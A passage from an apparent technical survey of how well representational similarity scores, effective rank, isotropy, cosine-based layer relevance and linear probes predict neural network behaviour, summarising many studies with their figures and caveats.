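The results for individual networks are just as uneven. Among BERTs that classify film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with similarity of outputs, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but −0.06 with similarity of accuracy. Among ResNet18 image classifiers, the figures were 0.30 and 0.36. Another test used networks trained on data with a planted shortcut, which revealed the label more reliably for some networks than for others. CKA separated the resulting groups of image classifiers perfectly, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.38 on the BERTs. Small choices in the calculation also mattered. For one kind of graph network, Procrustes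 distance had a correlation of 0.63 with similarity of outputs when the representations were first scaled to the same size, and −0.18 when they were not.

The two output tests are hard because the networks in each differ only in their random seeds and there are just ten of them per dataset. Low correlations in these tests are compatible with the high ones in Ding and colleagues' first two rows. The scores can often distinguish very different representations, but they are much less reliable for ranking networks that behave almost alike. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (2023) similarly reports in its abstract that small models trained on an artificial language did not always make similar predictions when their representations were similar.

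CKA has recently had success with a different kind of behaviour, how models interact with each other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 open-weight language models play games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. In one game, a player gives a one-word hint and the other has to guess the secret word. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. Similar pairs also cooperated more in three economic games, but the stories and haiku they wrote together were less novel.

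These relationships held after controls for model size and for the performance gap between the two models, but they are still correlations. Models with overlapping training data might have similar representations and also make the same associations between words, in which case CKA would predict the guesses even though the geometry didn't cause them. A correlation is enough for someone who only wants to choose a pair of models. Potter and colleagues found the strongest relationship in the early layers, and suggest that shared understanding of words may explain it.

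### Equal scores and different organisation

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tried to change a network's internal organisation without changing its scores. They trained small image classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For half of the networks, they added a term to the training objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Units in the ordinary networks tended to respond to several digits.

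Over 20 seeds of each kind, the specialised networks were about as similar to ordinary ones as ordinary ones were to each other.

| Measure, relative to ordinary networks | Ordinary | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last row uses Bertram and colleagues' measure, which treats each unit as a point, placed according to the inputs that unit responds to, and compares the shapes of the two networks' clouds of points. They also traced which units contributed to each digit and found that the specialised networks relied on more separate groups of units.

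Part of this result follows from the definitions, because these scores do not change under rotation, and a rotation can turn a layer of specialist units into a layer of generalist ones. Bertram and colleagues accept that earlier work had established this. It is a serious gap for someone who wants to know which units do what, but networks that differ in this way do not necessarily compute different functions.

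The evidence that the function differed is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2%. The difference was statistically significant overall but not at any single level of blur, and at the mildest level the specialised networks were slightly ahead. The similarity scores did fall when Bertram and colleagues made the push towards specialisation five times stronger. CKA dropped to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897, while accuracy on clean digits was still 98.3%. The experiment therefore shows that similarity scores can miss a large reorganisation and a small loss of robustness.

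The gap was larger in their recordings from mice. They compared the responses of small groups of neurons in the visual cortex with those of the full population. In one dataset, correlation-based scores stayed near their maximum whether the chosen neurons were spread across the response types or bunched together. But the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each response by the ones closest to it, fell from 0.80 for the spread-out neurons to 0.20 for the bunched ones. A model that matches a brain area's similarity table may therefore match only what a small part of the area does.

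### Do larger models converge?

Similarity scores that rise with model size are also the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if one model learns from text and another from images.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size alone can raise its similarity scores. With a fixed number of inputs, wider layers produce more similarity by chance. For N inputs and purely random activations spread evenly over D directions, the expected linear CKA between two unrelated networks is roughly D/(N + D), or about 0.80 with 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs. The effect is smaller for real representations, which usually occupy fewer directions, but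 it can still mislead. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same warning about CKA. Depth adds another bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that they compare its representation of one sentence with the other model's representation of a different one. They recompute the final score on many shuffles and choose a threshold c that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. The score T on unshuffled data then becomes (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c. After this correction, the rise with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other scores based on the whole similarity table, but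 remained for scores that count how many of an input's nearest neighbours the two models share.

They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the "local" part of that conclusion. A count of shared neighbours depends only on which inputs are close to each other, whereas CKA also depends on how close they are. Comparing the two scores therefore changes both whether the measure is local or global and whether it uses distances. To separate these, the paper adds a global score that ignores distances. For each model, this method connects all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that the two models' trees share.

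They compared 12 language models with 17 image models on 1,024 captioned pictures. Shared neighbours and shared links both generally increased with model size, even after the correction for chance, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models. You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ),

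where d and d′ are the normalised distances in the two models and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to about 0.39. The neighbour score then kept 39% of its original value and the link score 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%.

A stricter standard necessarily lowers the scores, so those percentages alone are not evidence against convergence. It is more telling that the scores also rose less with model size as the standard became stricter. Larger models are more alike in which pictures and captions they group together, but there is much less evidence that they are more alike in the distances between items. A rising score therefore shows convergence only in what that score compares. None of these experiments tested whether the models behave more alike, which would be hard to define for a language model and an image model.

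### Drift after fine-tuning

Developers can also compute a similarity score between a model and its updated version to guess whether the update did any harm. Tonmoy (2026) argues in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient* that this does not work. The study is small and has a single author, with mostly three seeds per condition, but Tonmoy reports enough detail for readers to check the argument.

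The main experiments use E5, a model that turns text into vectors for search. Tonmoy fine-tuned it in two ways. Contrastive training, which E5 had originally used to learn search, moves a query closer to the passage that answers it and further from other passages. Hidden-word training has the model do a different task, filling in missing words. Other versions had random changes to their weights. The table gives the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that remained after the update, the CKA with the original model, and the change in search quality, in percentage points, on the benchmarks MS MARCO (web search) and NFCorpus (medical search).

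| Update to E5 | Neighbours kept | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random change | 0.973 | 0.9998 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive, few weights trained | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise on all weights | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive, all weights trained | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Hidden words, MS MARCO | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

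Drift is only loosely matched across the models, although Tonmoy describes it as matched and emphasises how much the damage varies. The two models that drifted furthest are also the two most damaged, as someone who relied on drift would have predicted. This difference in drift therefore favours the proxy, but Tonmoy calls it conservative for the paper's claim. Across the six updates, the rank correlation between CKA and the change in search quality is 0.94 on both benchmarks.

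The table does show that it is hard to infer the amount of damage from the CKA score. CKA is less than 0.08 lower after hidden-word training on MS MARCO than after contrastive training of a few weights, but the loss on MS MARCO is about five times as large. That contrastive update and random noise have the closest CKA scores, 0.884 and 0.880, yet the noise did much more harm on NFCorpus and slightly less on MS MARCO. Stopping hidden-word training while CKA is still around 0.88 and measuring the damage then would be a tighter test of the training objective.

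Similarity and performance diverge more clearly in BERT. BERT originally learned by filling in hidden words, so more training of that kind changed it little. It kept 0.836 of its neighbours and gained 1.17 points on NFCorpus. Contrastive training on the same passages kept only 0.321 of the neighbours but raised the score by 15.95 points, from about 7% to 23%. Anyone who treated drift as a sign of damage would have rejected the better update.

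Tonmoy's preregistered design called for both versions to drift by a similar amount, keeping between 0.28 and 0.36 of their neighbours, but the hidden-word version fell far outside that range. On NFCorpus, the larger drift did go with the larger change in behaviour, so drift might still indicate how much behaviour has changed in either direction. Even that use looks doubtful across models. On MS MARCO, the hidden-word version of BERT kept 0.836 of its neighbours and improved by 6.7 points, while E5 after contrastive training kept 0.597 and lost only 2.1 points.

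Tonmoy recommends using these scores to detect that a model has changed, and testing the model on the task to see the effect of the change. Even for detection, a fixed threshold should only be used with a fixed set of inputs, because the size of the drop in score can depend on the inputs. For one fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that links images with text, Tonmoy found that the neighbour score dropped by 67% on images from the fine-tuning data and by 29% on general images.

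## Do rank, isotropy and angles within one network predict how well it performs?

Effective rank, isotropy and the angles between vectors can be computed from one network and some inputs, often without labels, whereas a similarity score also requires another network or an earlier version of the same one. Developers have therefore used these measures to decide, for example, which training run to keep or which layers to delete. This works only if the measures predict how well a network performs and how much each layer contributes to that performance.

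### Effective rank

The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a representation matrix measure how far the points extend along each principal direction. Dividing each one by their total gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

A matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) has an effective rank of 4, while one with singular values (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an effective rank of about 1.18. Both have an ordinary rank of 4, which counts every nonzero singular value.

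Noise can raise the effective rank. Suppose we add random noise to the second representation. The noise is independent of the inputs and has a singular value of 0.5 in every direction. To a good approximation, the squared singular values of the representation and the noise add, so the effective rank rises from 1.18 to about 3.7. The representation contains no more information about the inputs than before, and that information is harder to extract.

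*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proposed using effective rank to choose between image encoders trained without labels. These encoders learn to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph. Training can go wrong by squeezing all photographs into a few directions, which a developer without labels may not notice. Rank also limits linear probes, which cannot increase the rank of their input and so cannot fit targets that need more directions than the representation has. Garrido and colleagues therefore argue that the best achievable training accuracy rises with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes.

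They tested the idea on 110 models from five training methods, using 11 image datasets. Within a method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy. They then used rank to choose settings such as the learning rate. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the resulting accuracy was on average less than half a percentage point below what they got by choosing settings by labelled accuracy, and 1.4 points below at worst. With another measure, α-ReQ, which fits a curve to how quickly the variances shrink from one direction to the next, accuracy was at least nine points lower in two of the nine searches.

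Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. When they tuned one setting of the VICReg training method, the network chosen by rank scored 51.1% at telling car models apart, while the one chosen by ImageNet accuracy scored 55.7%. They also advise against using rank to compare different training methods, because other differences between the methods affect performance too. Whether high rank is necessary also depends on the task, since a single direction can be enough to separate two classes.

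### What else changes the rank

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards using only a fixed record of earlier play. Aviral Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that the effective rank of the last hidden layer often collapsed during offline training, and that performance fell with it. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) explains why a causal link seemed plausible. The agent computes the value of a situation as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. If very different situations produce nearly the same activations, the agent has difficulty learning different values for them.

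Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested this link with many more models and settings. They defined effective rank differently, as the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the total. For singular values (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), this gives 3, while the other definition gives 1.18, so values from the two definitions are not comparable.

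On Atari video games, rank and score rose together when the researchers varied only the learning rate of one algorithm with a small batch size. When they included more models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Several changes raised the rank without improving play:

- Replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that stays between −1 and 1, raised the rank by about 67 on average. Among the tanh networks, rank had little relation to score.
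- An additional training objective, which taught the network to recognise altered versions of the same screen, prevented the collapse if it had a large enough weight. But the agents then played worse.
- Agents trained to copy the recorded moves had much higher rank than agents trained to estimate the value of each move, but got lower scores.

Dead units probably explain much of the original correlation. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every input, and a layer's rank cannot exceed its number of live units. High learning rates killed many units, which lowered the rank and left the network less able to learn. Rank and performance could therefore fall together without the low rank causing the poor performance.

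The best predictor of performance also changed during training. Gulcehre and colleagues used rank to choose a learning rate and measured the regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. The average regret was 0.24 after 2 million training steps and 0.40 after 20 million. When they instead chose the network with the fewest dead units, regret fell from 0.45 to 0.25 over the same period. Nobody could have known which measure to trust without already knowing how the agents performed.

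Klein and colleagues think rank still has one use despite these results, because its collapse to a very small value by the end of training reliably identifies agents that have failed to learn enough. The timing matters, because Gulcehre and colleagues also saw the rank fall to single digits within the first few updates, with no harm to the agent.

### Newer tests of rank

Three tests on image encoders give little support for using rank as a general measure of quality. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) finds that, on most of its six datasets, models with nearly the highest possible rank cover almost the full range of accuracies. In *Manekko* (2026), which compares encoders for 3D medical scans, the encoder with by far the highest rank performs worse than at least three others. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain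 MRI* (2026) finds that sorting four encoders by rank gives a different order from sorting them by how well they detect disease. All three comparisons mix training methods, which Garrido and colleagues had warned against, so they do not refute using rank to compare models trained with the same method.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) challenges that narrower use more seriously, because it follows encoders during training. In the runs where the encoder got worse, RankMe and eight other label-free signals improved after the decline began. α-ReQ correctly got worse, but in the runs without a decline, choosing a checkpoint by α-ReQ lost more performance than keeping the last one (a median of 0.029 against 0.0006).

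The evidence from language models is more favourable but less direct. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small models with different sizes, amounts of data and training settings, and describes effective rank as "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. This is the rank of the weights that turn the final hidden vector into a score for each possible next word, and it may differ from the rank of the activations. For activations, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that RankMe goes through three phases during pretraining, with the same pattern at different depths. A single value would be hard to interpret without knowing which phase the model was in.

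There is also little reason to compute rank unless it predicts performance better than measures the developer already has, such as the training loss. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) notes that an earlier study found a good correlation between a version of RankMe and the performance of speech models, but did not report how well the training loss predicted performance.

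*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why higher rank can help or hurt even when the information stays the same. Suppose a representation has two independent features, and a linear probe uses them to predict a target. Enlarging one feature and shrinking the other loses no information, but a penalty on the probe's weights favours the larger feature, as it did in the two-component example. If the penalty is 1 and the target is a single feature with variance λ before scaling to unit variance, the probe's error is 1/(λ + 1)². The paper's example changes the two variances from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8), which gives:

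| Variances | Effective rank | Error if the target is the first feature | Error if it is the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The paper computes the effective rank from variances rather than singular values. The higher-rank representation is worse for the first target and much better for the second. For a target that mixes the two, the higher-rank representation is better unless the first feature accounts for more than about 83% of the target's variance. So higher rank may be a reasonable choice when the task is unknown, but it can be the wrong one for a known task.

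### Isotropy

Points are isotropic if they have the same variance in every direction. A standard measure, IsoScore, starts from the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the d principal directions. The published calculation has several steps, but they simplify to

IsoScore = (P − 1) / (d − 1), where P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The score is 1 if all the variances are equal and 0 if only one is nonzero. For the singular values (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), it is about 0.0002. P is a kind of effective rank, so isotropy and rank are closely related.

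Researchers first favoured isotropy because a model that hardly uses most of its dimensions seems to waste them. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath removed the strongest directions from a set of word vectors and improved results on word similarity tests. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between vectors in BERT and GPT-2 approached 1, which suggested that the vectors lay in a narrow cone. Other researchers argued that this narrow spread hid linguistic information and hurt performance.

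Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, object that the average cosine does not measure isotropy. For points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, the average cosine between points is about 0. Moving the circle's centre to (10, 0) raises every cosine to at least 0.98, although the points are exactly as spread out as before. The average cosine mostly reflects how far the centre of the data is from the origin. When Rudman and Eickhoff trained models with a penalty on the average cosine, the centre moved but the isotropy stayed close to zero.

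Rudman and Eickhoff then changed isotropy directly by fine-tuning BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine language tasks with an added loss term that could raise or lower a stabilised version of IsoScore. Lowering it improved the average result in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, left one unchanged and made five worse. Most of the gains were under one percentage point, and the method had two extra settings to tune, which gave it more chances than the baseline to find a good result. The more convincing evidence is that performance tended to fall as isotropy rose across the whole range of settings, most clearly on three of the tasks. They tested only fine-tuning, and leave open whether isotropy would also do harm during pretraining.

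Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy conflicts with what helps a classifier. A classifier benefits when examples of the same class lie close together and far from other classes, but they argue that isotropy requires all points to be far apart, including those of the same class. When they adjusted sentence and word vectors to improve classification, the clusters became tighter and IsoScore, a measure of isotropy, fell. The correlation between cluster tightness and IsoScore ranged from −0.81 to −0.98 across the four tasks.

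Tight clusters can be isotropic, so the argument does not hold in general. Isotropy requires equal variance in every direction, not large distances between all points. For example, four tight clusters at the corners of a square are perfectly isotropic in two dimensions. Tight clustering and isotropy necessarily conflict only when there are no more clusters than dimensions, because k tight clusters can spread over at most k − 1 directions. This is usually the case in language models. With ten tight clusters in BERT's 768 dimensions, IsoScore cannot exceed about 0.01, however well the classifier works.

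Other tasks need finer distinctions. A search engine has to rank passages by how well they answer a query, and tight clusters would make passages in the same cluster nearly indistinguishable. Mickus and colleagues point out that most of the evidence in favour of isotropy comes from such tasks, including word similarity and search.

In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) found this pattern within single models. The models they studied take a text and a prompt describing what the vector is for, and turn the text into a vector. They gave each model the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and changed only the prompt. The table gives the IsoScore for three of the models.

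| Purpose in the prompt | gte-Qwen2 | E5-mistral | Nomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.156 |
| Clustering | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.136 |
| Search query | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.211 |
| Search passage | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.193 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.213 |

With a classification prompt and only the first two of its 3,584 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification, slightly more than an older model, E5-large, scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Search was more sensitive to removing dimensions, and its score fell by about 1.5 points when the researchers kept 512.

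Isotropy can help explain how one model adapts to different tasks, but it is not a good way to choose between models. Larger models tended to have lower IsoScores than smaller ones, even though they performed better. The small version of E5, for example, had an IsoScore of 0.44 on search queries, far above gte-Qwen2's.

Low isotropy may also help outside language. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) studies networks that plan by predicting the results of possible actions. The effective rank in its runs was between 74 and 111 out of 192, so the representations were uneven but far from collapsed.

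### Layers that barely change the vector's direction

If a layer leaves a transformer's residual stream pointing in almost the same direction as before, it is natural to suspect that the model could do without that layer. Developers who want smaller models have used this idea to decide which layers to delete. Their score for a layer is

1 − cos(x, y),

where x is the vector before the layer and y the vector after it, averaged over the words in a sample of text. A low score supposedly means that the layer is unimportant.

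Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that scoring a layer's relevance by cosine similarity can be completely wrong. For any labelled set of distinct inputs and any ε > 0, they construct a transformer that labels every input correctly, but removing its lowest-scoring intermediate layer, which has a score of ε, makes every label wrong.

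The construction relies on later layers amplifying a small change. Suppose a layer picks up the answer from an earlier word and changes the vector from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1) for "yes" or (10, −0.1) for "no". The layer's score is only about 0.00005. A later layer multiplies the second number by 1,000, and the output depends on whether the result is positive or negative. Without the first layer, the second number would stay at 0 and the later layer would have nothing to amplify. A layer that makes a large change in a direction that doesn't affect the output would get a high score despite being useless.

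The theorem shows that such a transformer can exist, but not how common the problem is in trained models. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore removed layers one at a time from three language models, OLMo, Mistral and Pythia, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low cosine score, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average and left the model doing no better than guessing on one set of science questions.

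Across all the layers the researchers tested, a higher cosine score went with a larger loss of accuracy, but only weakly. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, where −1 would be perfect prediction. These figures exclude the first two and last two layers, which the researchers considered easy to recognise as important. This is a fair test of whether the score can distinguish the middle layers, but the correlations might have been stronger with the easy cases included.

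Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine score misjudged a layer's importance in 93.8% of cases. They ranked 28 layers and counted any difference in position as an error, even if a layer came sixth instead of fifth. A random ranking would be wrong about 96% of the time by this standard, so the score is only slightly better than chance at finding a layer's exact position. Their figure for substantial errors, 53.6%, is more relevant because few people need the exact position.

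The choice of measure also affects what researchers conclude about the model. Cosine scores vary little with the text the model reads, and earlier work had concluded that the same layers are unimportant for most tasks. But the effect of removing a layer depended on the task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on mathematics problems but only about 1% on programming. Removing layer 23 from Mistral improved its mathematics by about 25% and worsened its programming by about 6%.

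Another study had used cosine scores to delete layers from LLaMA-3-8B and concluded that reasoning tasks need nearly all of them. Hinostroza and colleagues instead ranked the layers by how much accuracy the model lost without each one. They removed 22% of the layers and kept accuracy above 75% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage. They accept that the cosine score takes much less computation and has worked well for shrinking models used for many tasks.

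Sparse autoencoders have raised a similar problem. They rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope each direction will have a clear meaning. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how few directions it uses and how accurately it reconstructs the activations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 sparse autoencoders and found that better scores on these proxies did not reliably lead to better results in practical tests. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did slightly worse on these proxies but much better at separating different concepts.

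### Measures that fit the task

Rank, isotropy and the cosine score do not depend on what the network is supposed to compute. A measure that takes account of the structure of the inputs or the task may predict performance better. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measured how 25 copies of BERT, differing only in their random seeds, represented single words and short sequences of words. Some of the measurements, taken before fine-tuning, correlated with how well the copies later did on two language tasks. With several measures and only 25 models, though, some correlation could arise by chance.

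Zeng and Wang (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, because they also changed the geometry. In their task, a model sees one of four made-up words, answers "left" or "right", and learns whether it was correct. At some point, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that infers the reversal from its first mistake can get the other words right straight away, instead of having to relearn each one by getting it wrong. Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on the next word after that first mistake was significantly above chance.

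They measured how the model represented which of the two sets of rules was in force, in two main ways:

- Generalisation: they trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of rules apart using some conditions, such as two of the words, and tested it on others.
- Parallelism: they took the direction from the representation under one set of rules to the representation under the other, and checked whether this direction was the same across conditions.

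Sessions with inference scored higher on both generalisation and parallelism. When the conditions were words, generalisation was 0.850 with inference and 0.754 without, and parallelism was 0.495 with inference and 0.407 without. A probe could identify the word itself almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so the difference was specific to the information the model needed for the inference, as one would hope with a measure of function.

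Zeng and Wang then trained models to make the directions more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text, and this improved the behaviour that the geometric measure was a proxy for. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the word after the first mistake rose from 45% to 63%.

It is less certain that the geometry itself was responsible for the improvement. Computing the training objective requires knowing each example's rules, response and outcome, so the training may have taught the model about the task in other ways. A comparison between layers partly answers this objection. Applying the objective to the higher layers improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points, while applying it to the lower layers improved accuracy by only about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

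Even in this favourable case, more parallel directions did not always mean more inference. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%, with an average parallelism of 0.64 across all layers. Training the higher layers for parallelism raised the parallelism of those layers to about 0.87 but produced inference much less often. Choosing the model with the higher score would probably have meant choosing the worse one, although the comparison is rough because the two scores cover different layers.

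## What does a successful probe show about a network?

Rank and isotropy describe a whole representation, but a probe tests for one chosen property, such as whether a statement is true or a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activations. Showing that the network relies on the property requires other evidence, although people often draw that conclusion from the probe alone.

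### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs whose labels they know, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear function to them. The network's own weights stay fixed. For an activation vector a, the probe computes

score = w · a + b,

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. For a yes-or-no property, the usual method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and makes the correct labels as probable as possible. For a number, such as a year of birth, it is least squares.

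Researchers then test the probe on inputs it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of these that it labels correctly. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for an exactly reversed ranking. Tonmoy found that the details of training could change a probe's accuracy by up to 28.5 points.

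### Present, easy to read, or used

A probe's high accuracy on new inputs is good evidence that the layer contains information about the property. If the probe is linear, its accuracy is also evidence that the information is easy to read. Accuracy provides very little evidence about whether the network uses the information, though a high score may persuade people that it does.

The subtracting network from earlier shows why. Its hidden layer holds the inputs x₁ and x₂, and its output is x₁ − x₂. A linear probe with weights (1, 1) reads the sum x₁ + x₂ from the hidden layer without error. But the sum has no effect on the output, since adding 5 to both hidden units raises the sum by 10 and leaves the output unchanged.

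Saying that a property is present in a layer is a weak claim, because any property that can be worked out from the input is also present in every layer that loses nothing about the input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, could read a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

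*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tried to distinguish the information present in 14 language models from the information they use. Its probes identified which category of system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) a model had received, with accuracy averaging 97.8% and exceeding 85% at every layer, against 21% for guessing. For safety prompts, however, CKA between the conditions stayed near 1, and the paper concludes that the models encoded the safety instruction without changing their computation in response. The probes show that the information was present, but the CKA result is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because CKA can stay near 1 even when a small component that determines the output disappears.

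### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In their main task, a probe labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

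Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. The table compares this with the selectivity of probes that have a hidden layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
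| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one, so its slightly better score is poor evidence about ELMo. The control shows how much the probe could memorise, but the probe may not use all of that capacity on the real task, so 92.8 points of its real score did not necessarily come from memorising.

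Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which would help a probe that mostly memorizes each word's usual part of speech.

Other researchers have criticised the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorising and looks nothing like language, because it gives "love" only one label when the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random labels. That would make it the least selective probe in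 the comparison, but another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite. The random labels depend on word identity, which the representation contains, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. This penalises a probe that needs a lot of effort to fit the labels, and the paper argues that it requires less tuning than selectivity.

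A control works best when it reproduces the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, so they had found more than position. On average, their AUROC was higher than the control's by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

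### Comparing with an untrained network

A network with random weights still mixes and transforms its inputs, and a probe can often use the result. Comparing probe scores on the same architecture before and after training shows how much training added.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the baseline kept ELMo's word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine them. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.1% on this baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone showed no benefit from training those layers. But selectivity was 1.6 on the baseline and 8.8 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the baseline. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), which studies data from particle detectors, also found that probes on random networks did much better than a naive classifier.

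Training sometimes makes a large difference to probe accuracy. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested 164 concepts in a language model's residual stream. Median accuracy was 0.653 before training and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, while probes with shuffled labels scored 0.50. But accuracy had barely changed by the end of training, at 0.999, so the probes could not show what the model learned after the first checkpoint.

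### Varying the probe's capacity and regularisation

More flexible probes sometimes detect information that linear ones miss. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were better than linear ones at predicting whether an answer was correct, in every layer of three models. For Gemma-2-2b, the nonlinear probe's AUROC was about 0.76 and the linear probe's was 0.71. When a more flexible probe scores higher, researchers need a control task to tell whether it has detected more information in the representation or can just memorise more easily.

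Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can change what a linear probe reads even if its accuracy hardly changes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a least-squares probe puts on each principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

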